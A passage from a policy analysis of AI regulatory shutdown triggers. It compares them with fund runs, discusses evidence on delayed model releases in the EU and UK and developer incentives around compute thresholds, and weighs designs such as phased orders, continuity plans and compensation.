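A run on a fund speeds up because each investor who leaves uses up cash and brings the restriction on withdrawals closer for everyone else. AI customers mostly do not affect one another this way. If a law firm cancels its subscription to a model, that does not make the government more likely to shut the model down. A developer could still lose customers before an expected order, but probably more slowly than a fund loses investors.

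Withholding products is the best-documented way that developers or customers might react. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% of releases reached the EU later than the United States, or not at all. The figure for Britain was 7%. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain. The delays rarely affected the top-ranked model. Britain never waited for it, and the EU waited only once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

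The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each of 68 delays and non-releases. They tentatively attributed 56 to regulation, mainly data protection law. Another nine had causes such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. These judgements are the weakest part of the study. A company may prefer to blame regulation when its product was not ready, and nobody can observe when it would have released the same model under different rules.

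The study also provides little evidence about last-resort triggers, because it covers reactions to laws already in force. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not enforce them until after that period ended. The comparison with Britain is more useful. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, and GovAI thinks the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to AI. If so, a vague trigger could keep products out of a market even if officials never used it.

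Developers may hurry releases to get ahead of a law, though this is a conjecture based on their incentives. Suppose a testing law will cover every model released from 1 January, and a developer's new model needs safety tests until the end of that month. The developer can avoid the law by cutting the tests short and releasing the model on 31 December. The AI Act created a mild version of this incentive, because it gave models already on the market by August 2025 two extra years to comply. The danger is greater if the developer publishes the weights, since no later order can recall them. A careless release could also alarm officials and bring restrictions closer for every other developer, giving them reason to hurry too. This would be the closest AI equivalent to a run on a fund. Developers could rush training runs for the same reason if a law exempted models already in training.

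It is also plausible that AI developers would stay just below a compute threshold, and fund managers' efforts to stay above 30% show how strong such an incentive can be. A developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations could avoid the EU's presumption of systemic risk by cutting its training run by 10%. It would probably lose little capability, and it could use the savings to let the model reason longer when it answers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that rules for frontier AI become harder to apply as developers find ways to improve models other than larger initial training runs, but it does not show that any developer has deliberately stayed below a threshold. Avoidance is more likely among smaller companies, because the leading developers would have to give up far more than 10% of their computing power. A threshold still does some good if it leads a company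 to train a less dangerous model.

The claim that customers will avoid a supplier that might be switched off is also conjecture. The June 2026 order showed that the risk is real, but nobody has published a good figure for the losses. The nearest survey evidence is weak. ITPro's *UK firms are pulling ahead of EU competitors in the AI race* reports that four in ten French chief executives, a third of German ones and a fifth of British ones said they had cancelled an AI project because of regulatory uncertainty. But the survey asked about unclear rules in general, and its publisher, Dataiku, sells AI software.

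Customers are more likely to add a second supplier than to leave the first. If an 18-day shutdown would cost a company £900,000 and a backup costs £60,000 a year, the backup pays for itself once the annual chance of a shutdown exceeds about 7%. But rival suppliers have limited computing capacity. If customers expected an order within days, they might all rush to reserve that capacity at once, and each would make the others worse off by doing so.

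### Designs that reduce disruption

Keeping the threshold secret may not stop people from acting on it. The SEC rejected a similar idea from some fund companies, which wanted boards to be able to suspend withdrawals without a fixed threshold. The SEC replied that investors would then fear a suspension whenever markets looked shaky, so the worry could spread from funds near a threshold to all funds. With a secret AI threshold, developers also could not deliberately stay below the limit, because they would not know what it was, so only the test questions should stay secret.

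Using several indicators makes a trigger harder to predict and to game. Chen recommends that regulators look for direct evidence that a market has stopped working, since price alone is a poor guide. An AI regulator could similarly combine training compute with test results and incident reports. This costs more to run and forces a trade-off between missing dangerous models and wrongly flagging safe ones. Suppose each of two independent indicators catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. A regulator that acts only when both agree will wrongly flag 1% of safe models but catch 81% of dangerous ones. If it acts on either indicator, it will catch 99% but wrongly flag 19%.

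Notice periods suit permanent rules better than emergencies. The new fund fee shows that long notice can allow an orderly exit, but an AI developer could use the same time to release a model early. Legislators can remove most of the incentive to do so by applying the rule to existing models as well, though developers would then have to rework products they built under the old rules. In an emergency, people remain exposed to the danger during the notice period.

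A phased order starts with a limited restriction and extends it only if necessary. An official could first stop a developer from adding customers, then disable the model's ability to run code, and shut the model down completely only if the danger continued. This would spare many users, but it would protect people more slowly. It also requires systems that can separate one function or group of users from another, which Anthropic could not do for foreign users in June. China's experience suggests that people may also treat the first step as a warning of the last. Each step should therefore require new evidence, so that a restriction on new customers does not imply that a shutdown is coming.

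Continuity plans reduce the harm from an order, and so reduce the reason to flee. The Federal Reserve's lending had a similar effect on money market funds, because investors worried less about a fund running out of cash once it had another source. A hospital could keep a second model ready, or the regulator could let customers use an older version that lacks the dangerous ability. These plans require paying for testing and spare capacity that may never be needed. Regulators would also have to check the plans against one another, because many companies may have named the same backup supplier.

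Compensation would give customers less reason to leave early, and it would make officials face the cost of a mistaken order. Britain's NC12 would have let some operators ask a court for it, though not those that simply obeyed a shutdown order. If a shutdown cost customers £10 million a day for 18 days, paying half their losses would cost the public £90 million. Full payment would leave customers with little reason to arrange a backup, and even half might make a minister hesitate in a real emergency. The government could recover the money from a developer whose negligence had caused the danger, but this would give developers another reason to hide problems.
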